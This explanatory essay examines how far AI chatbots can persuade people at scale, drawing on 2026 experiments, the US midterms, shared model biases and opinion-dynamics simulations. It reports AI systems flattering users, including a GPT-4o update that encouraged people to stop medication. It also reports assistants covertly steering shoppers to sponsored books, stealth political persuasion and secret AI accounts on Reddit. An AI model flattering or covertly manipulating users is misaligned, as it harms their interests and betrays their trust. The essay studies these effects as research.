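Slammer infected nearly every vulnerable machine within ten minutes because a computer processes whatever arrives. A person has to notice a message, decide to read it and keep reading. If a belief spread by word of mouth and the number of believers doubled every week, it would take 30 doublings, or about seven months, to get from one person to a billion. At Slammer's first-minute rate, 30 doublings would take a little over four minutes. Seven months gives journalists, rivals and governments time to notice the belief and argue against it.

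Political scientists divide persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) accounted for both steps when comparing the costs of chatbots and ordinary campaigning in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. According to Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, they estimated that a language model costs 48 to 75 dollars per voter persuaded, compared with 100 dollars for traditional methods. Generating the model's messages costs almost nothing, so most of its cost per voter is presumably for getting people to listen.

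Campaigns that let chatbots text voters in 2026 also found that few people engaged. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people, or 1.7 per cent, had a conversation with the chatbot. The Democratic firm Vector Political sent more than 3 million texts and got about 35,000 conversations, or 1.2 per cent. In the American election experiment, about one participant in 25 changed their stated vote after talking to an AI. If Parsi's 400 voters had responded the same way, the 23,000 texts would have won him about 16 votes.

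The people who reply may be easier to persuade than that. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, told CBS News that 10 to 20 per cent of them stay for at least an hour, whereas the median conversation in the American experiment lasted about six minutes. But even if all of Parsi's 400 had changed their vote, the chatbot would have persuaded fewer than 2 per cent of the people it texted.

### One system that speaks to everyone

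In the earlier worm example, an attack that worked on a third of the machines died out after about three infections, because the other machines did not pass it on. A central system that speaks to everyone directly does not need people to pass its message on.

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week. The table shows two hypothetical ways a manipulative technique could reach people. In the first, it spreads by word of mouth, with each persuaded person telling two others. In the second, people get it directly from an assistant with 1.2 billion weekly users.

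| Share of people on whom the technique works | Spread by word of mouth | Delivered by one assistant to all its users |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Keeps growing | 960 million people |
| 50% | On the border between growth and decline | 600 million |
| 30% | Ends after 2 or 3 people on average | 360 million |
| 0.1% | Almost always ends with the first person | 1.2 million |

A persuasion technique that spreads by word of mouth dies out if too few people are susceptible to it, so diversity can protect nearly everybody. An AI assistant that reaches each person directly has no such threshold, so the number of victims falls only in proportion to the share of susceptible people. A technique that works on one person in a thousand would die out as a rumour, but an assistant with more than a billion users could use it successfully on more than a million of them. Diversity would still protect the other 999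 in every thousand.

Even 1.2 billion people are about one in seven of the world's population, well short of "most". Broadcasting also reached large audiences long before chatbots. An assistant can reply, which made the conversations in the British experiments 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a fixed message. That is a useful advantage for a campaigner, but nobody has compromised a whole population by television, and increasing its persuasive effect by about half would not be enough to do so.

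### Eight weeks of quiet argument

People mostly open a chatbot for their own purposes, so an attacker who controlled one would have to work a subject into unrelated conversations or wait for it to come up. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested the second approach in a preregistered field experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic naturally arose, without telling them it was trying to persuade them. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third did the same before having one openly persuasive conversation.

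Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. These effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

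The stealth effect may be zero. If the three groups were about the same size, a simple comparison of two of them has a margin of error of about 0.085 standard deviations, more than twice the measured effect. With that margin, the true effect could be as large as about 0.12, or a third of what one open conversation achieved. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would narrow the margin.

There are two likely reasons for the gap. Users may seldom have raised the policy, giving the chatbot few chances to argue, or the chatbot may have argued too gently to change many minds. An attacker could address the first problem by choosing a subject that people bring up every day, and the second by arguing harder and accepting more risk of discovery. Comparing people who often discussed the policy with those who rarely did would help show which reason matters more, though people who keep raising a subject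 probably also have firmer opinions about it.

Kalla had also helped find large effects in surveys. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two survey experiments with 19,145 people and found that language models outperformed standard campaign adverts. Since Kalla published that result first, it is unlikely that he was determined to show that AI can't persuade.

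### The dispute over missing effects

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency has access to a superhuman persuader, its effects should be visible somewhere, and he finds none. He thinks experiments on AI persuasion test it in "easy mode" because participants volunteer their attention, the AI can write long and orderly paragraphs, and people treat it as a trusted source. He also suspects that people willing to take part do not hold their beliefs very strongly.

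Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, likewise thinks that being persuasive is the easy part. A persuader must first get someone's attention, then shift a view that the person may already hold firmly. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) similarly criticize the research for mostly examining forced exposure and ignoring whether people consider it legitimate for AI systems to contact them on a campaign's behalf.

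Nobody in this dispute denies the laboratory results. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children, so the effects extend beyond answers on an opinion scale. But the participants had already agreed to take part, whereas a street fundraiser first has to get people to stop.

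It is also unclear how much of an effect lasts until election day. David Rand, a senior author of the election experiments, told AFP that "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes", according to Vanguard. About half of the persuasive effect remained after a month in Britain, and a third in the United States. Rand said social scientists rarely find effects that last that long. A campaign could still benefit from an effect that halves in a month if it talked to people in the last few weeks before the vote.

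### The 2026 midterms

The American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were the first big test of AI persuasion outside the laboratory. Spending on AI-generated political adverts rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million, according to Erika Fowler of the Wesleyan Media Project, quoted in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. More than 90 per cent of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost.

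NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) describes an AI-generated ad from the Michigan Senate race that showed the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed and his allies riding in a Trojan horse with a banner reading "DEFINITELY NOT COMMUNISM". In Texas, Ken Paxton's campaign used AI video to show the Democrat James Talarico defacing a Bible. Both Democrats won. The Democratic strategist Basil Smikle thought such ads often failed because they were absurd. A programmer in Dallas remembered thinking "this is so clearly fake" but could not recall anything else about the ones he had seen.

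Tadepalli's best evidence is that the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He argues that if AI adverts had been changing minds, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted.

This is good evidence against a large effect but very weak evidence against a small one. Polls taken in October would already reflect any minds that adverts changed in September, so only later persuasion would show up as a polling error. A four-point error in the other direction would have hidden a half-point shift caused by late adverts. A candidate's defeat also does not show that his adverts failed, since he might have lost by more without them.

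More importantly, these adverts barely test what the experiments measured. The experiments found that an AI persuades by answering people at length with many specific facts, whereas the midterm adverts used AI to make pictures. Earlier research on 49 presidential adverts had found small effects regardless of who saw them, so the unremarkable result in 2026 is what one would expect of adverts in general.

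The count also favours adverts that people could recognise as AI-made. *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) identified them from news reports, on-screen disclaimers and visuals that looked artificial, and describes its total as a minimum. An advert with a script written by a language model and read by a real actor would probably be missed. If AI did help any campaign to persuade people, it may well have been through adverts like that.

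Foreign governments did no better at finding an audience. CNA reports that three groups of accounts linked to China got most of their attention from their own circles. A Russian operation called Doppelgänger used more than 50 fake accounts and over 150,000 posts on X to target American, Israeli and French politics at once. Tadepalli adds that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on covert influence, in 2024, scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

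DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, grants that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of persuasion campaigns, but treats their influence on public opinion as an open question. Producing more posts doesn't help much if the hard part has always been getting real people to read them.

### Easier targets and hidden influence

One reply to Tadepalli is that voters are unusually hard to reach, because they get unwanted messages from every side and have often made up their minds. Someone who asks an assistant which mortgage to take, or whether a lump needs a doctor, is already listening, while a canvasser has to work to get a voter's attention. An attacker who only needs to deceive one finance clerk, as in the Arup fraud, can put a great deal of effort into getting that person to listen.

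People may also be less guarded with a machine once they start talking to it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. Some believed they were talking to a person and others to a chatbot, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought it was a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more. They tended to see an AI's position as fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it.

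This seems to conflict with the experiments in which labelling a message as AI-written made no difference, but people in those experiments read a finished text and had nobody to argue with. If Tomaino is right, a label matters in conversation because it discourages people from objecting. That would be a weakness in how people treat machines generally, and it might be widespread. His example is a low-stakes question, though, and people may argue much harder about abortion or their savings.

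The second reply is that successful influence would go unnoticed. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told CNA that some attempts to sway the midterms might have escaped notice, and that people who were targeted have a reason to keep quiet. Covert AI persuasion has happened before. *How Far Did They Go?* analyses comments from AI accounts that unidentified researchers secretly ran in a Reddit debating forum. The researchers stopped after an ethical backlash, and Reddit let the forum's moderators release the comments. If the project had never become public, outsiders would have had no reason to count those debates as AI persuasion.

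That is a fair answer to anyone who argues from the lack of visible campaigns, but it does not answer Kalla, because a randomised experiment can detect influence that none of its participants noticed. The argument also applies only to fairly small or slow effects, since anything that changed most people's minds would show up in votes or sales even if nobody could explain it.

Some of the harm may not involve votes. Saifuddin Ahmed of Nanyang Technological University told CNA that fakes let people dismiss real evidence as invented, and that election results can't capture a gradual loss of trust. NHPR cites a University of California, San Diego figure that about 61 per cent of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the midterms. That concern was much more widespread than any measured effect. If people distrusted all video, they would be harder to fool with fakes, but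 a genuine recording would also be less useful for warning them.

### A few models for very many people

The word "monoculture" applies literally to the AI systems themselves. Everyone who uses a given model gets answers from a copy of the same program, so a fault in the model reaches all of them.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and the update made it flatter people and agree with them far too readily. The update reached users at once, much as CrowdStrike's faulty file had reached its customers. It didn't need a worm to spread it, and users didn't have to install anything. OpenAI withdrew it within days.

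Central control spread the mistake widely, but it also let OpenAI fix it quickly by restoring the old model for everybody. By contrast, thousands of servers were still vulnerable to Heartbleed five years after the patch, because each owner had to install it. But people whom the withdrawn model had encouraged to quit a job or stop their medication still remembered that advice. The fault was also easy to notice. If the update had made the model slightly warmer towards one political party, users might not have complained, and the update could have stayed in place for months.

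The GPT-4o update was an accident, but a government or a company could make such a change on purpose. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) is generally sceptical about AI persuasion and predicts that durably changing public opinion at scale will be difficult. It still lists state control over AI development among the more serious dangers, because a regime could build its preferred account of events into the technology. The regime would not need to find readers, since people would bring their questions to the AI. Kalla's result suggests that slanting the answers on one policy for eight weeks would achieve little. It is unclear whether slanting every answer for ten years would achieve more.

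### Whether different models are interchangeable

Competition between AI companies should help if their models have different faults. The best evidence that the models may share faults comes from a study of how they rewrite text. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models from five families, including GPT, Llama and Qwen, to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the original's voice and meaning. They used automatic classifiers to score how strongly each text supported or opposed its topic before and after editing.

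The models changed the opinions anyway, mostly in similar directions. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Tools That Can Steer Public Opinion Fall Outside Current Regulation*, the edits shifted opinions towards gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and away from atheism and the death penalty. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that the models are alike because they were trained on much of the same internet text. A user who switches from one company's assistant to another's may therefore get a similar slant.

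Asking a model for its opinion is a poor way to find out how it slants people's posts. The correlation between models' stated views and the direction in which they pushed posts was only 0.41. On atheism, the models expressed a favourable opinion when asked but made people's posts less favourable to it.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also found that how a company deploys a model can greatly affect its bias. They recreated the "Explain this post" feature on the platform X, which uses the model Grok, and ran it on 78 posts about abortion, half on each side. For posts in favour of abortion rights, 35 per cent of Grok's claims supported the post and 10 per cent opposed it. For posts against abortion, most claims supported the post and 4 per cent opposed it. They traced most of the imbalance to one of X's four guidelines, an instruction to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives".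 Without that instruction, the bias was no longer statistically significant.

This is evidence against a complete monoculture, since the rewriting models had pushed abortion posts the other way. But it is not very comforting, because one sentence in a company's instructions was enough to give a feature a political slant, and that slant would have reached everyone who pressed the button on X.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how well different models persuade shoppers when a company tells them to. They had 2,012 Americans choose an e-book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles, after secretly marking a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, and others talked to an assistant running on one of five models.

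| How the books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Assistant that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Assistant instructed to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Assistant instructed to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% |

The drop with labels was small enough to be due to chance. When the assistant tried to persuade without hiding it, only 22.3 per cent of people noticed any bias. The assistants wrote 67 more words on average about sponsored books than about unsponsored ones, and they added many more caveats to the unsponsored books. Criticising the alternatives was more strongly associated with people choosing a sponsored book than praising the sponsored book was.

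Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models and conclude that this persuasive ability belongs to the current generation of models as a class. The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because only about 80 people talked to each model under each set of instructions. The margin of error on the difference between two models was about 15 percentage points, before any correction for multiple comparisons, so the experiment would usually have missed a 10-point difference. Models did differ in the much larger survey experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le, where Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive of the seven tested and xAI's Grok was the least.

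So the models probably differ in strength but have similar tendencies. To an attacker, it matters more that all five could do the job when instructed.

It is less clear that anyone was exploited. After choosing, people could keep the book or take one dollar instead, and in every group most took the dollar. Many of them evidently did not care much which book they had picked, and people are easy to steer when they are nearly indifferent. When the researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored, the share of people who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups whose assistant had tried to persuade them, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept a book. By the reflection test, the rest were content with their choice.

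The experiment also helps explain Kalla's result. When the assistant hid its intent, its gain over neutral descriptions fell by about 60 per cent. In Kalla's experiment, the hidden approach had about 90 per cent less effect than open argument. The settings are too different for an exact comparison, but concealment probably does not account for the whole drop in Kalla's. The rest may be because people rarely talk to chatbots about economic policy.

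### Whether common assistants make people more alike

If hundreds of millions of people write with the help of similar models, their opinions and prose could become more similar, which would erode the diversity that is supposed to protect them. Tsirtsis and colleagues used a mathematical model of a social network to work out how this might happen.

In the model, everyone starts with an opinion between 0 and 100. At each step, a person's new opinion mixes her starting opinion with the average of what her contacts seem to think. An AI edits every post before others see it, moving it part of the way towards a fixed point that the AI treats as neutral. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" who never changes his mind and whom everyone listens to.

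If a population's average opinion is 40 and an AI moves each post a tenth of the way towards 80, the first round of editing makes the average post 4 points more favourable. The long-run change in people's opinions depends on how much weight they give their original opinions.

| Weight on original opinion | Long-run shift in the average opinion |
|---|---|
| 60% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 7.6 points |
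| 10% | 18.9 points |

Stubborn people dampen the bias, while impressionable people amplify it because they react to posts by others who have already shifted, and the AI then edits their reactions too. In simulations on a copy of part of Twitter's network, with about 80,000 accounts and 60 per cent of users letting an AI edit their posts, the final shift was up to 8.9 times as large as the initial bias.

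The calculation is correct, but no one has observed such a shift in a real population. In the simulations, people who adopt the tool use it for every post, and readers take each edited post as the writer's true opinion. Real users can reject an edit that overstates their view, and readers may discount prose that sounds like a chatbot.

The AI can also shift the average opinion without making opinions less diverse. Suppose half of the population starts at 20 and half at 60, everyone hears equally from everyone, and people put 30 per cent of the weight on their original opinion. Without the AI, the two groups settle at 34 and 46. With it, they settle at about 41.6 and 53.6, which is closer to the AI's position but still 12 points apart. Their edited posts are only 10.8 points apart, so in this example the AI makes people's writing more alike but leaves their views as different as they would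 be without it.

If people mostly listen to their own side, the AI does bring views closer together, but the loss of diversity is small even though it edits every post. When people give 90 per cent of their attention to others who started on the same side, the gap between the groups is about 27 points without the AI and 24 with it. The gap narrows because each side reads milder or stronger versions of its own posts, all edited towards the same point.

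The best evidence that views converge in practice is therefore indirect. Models share tendencies, and Tomaino, who studied whether users adopt an AI's biases, found that people argue less with a machine. But Kalla's chatbot deliberately tried to persuade people for eight weeks and hardly changed anyone's views. An accidental slant in an ordinary assistant should have even less effect over the same period, although it covers many more subjects and lasts much longer. Flattery would work against convergence, since an assistant that agrees with everyone reinforces what each person already thinks. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* also predicts that AI will strengthen existing patterns of behaviour more than it transforms them.

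Researchers could test directly whether AI assistants make people's opinions and writing more alike by giving some people an assistant for a year, withholding it from others, and comparing how much these vary within each group. If they compared only average opinions, they could miss convergence, because two camps can move towards each other without changing the average.

Convergence would also affect only some of the differences that matter. Framing and repetition already work on average across many countries and political camps, so people would not become more prone to them if their opinions became more similar. Convergence would make it easier for an attacker to write the message, because a lie has to fit what its audience believes. If more people believed the same things and trusted the same assistant to check them, one lie would fit more people.
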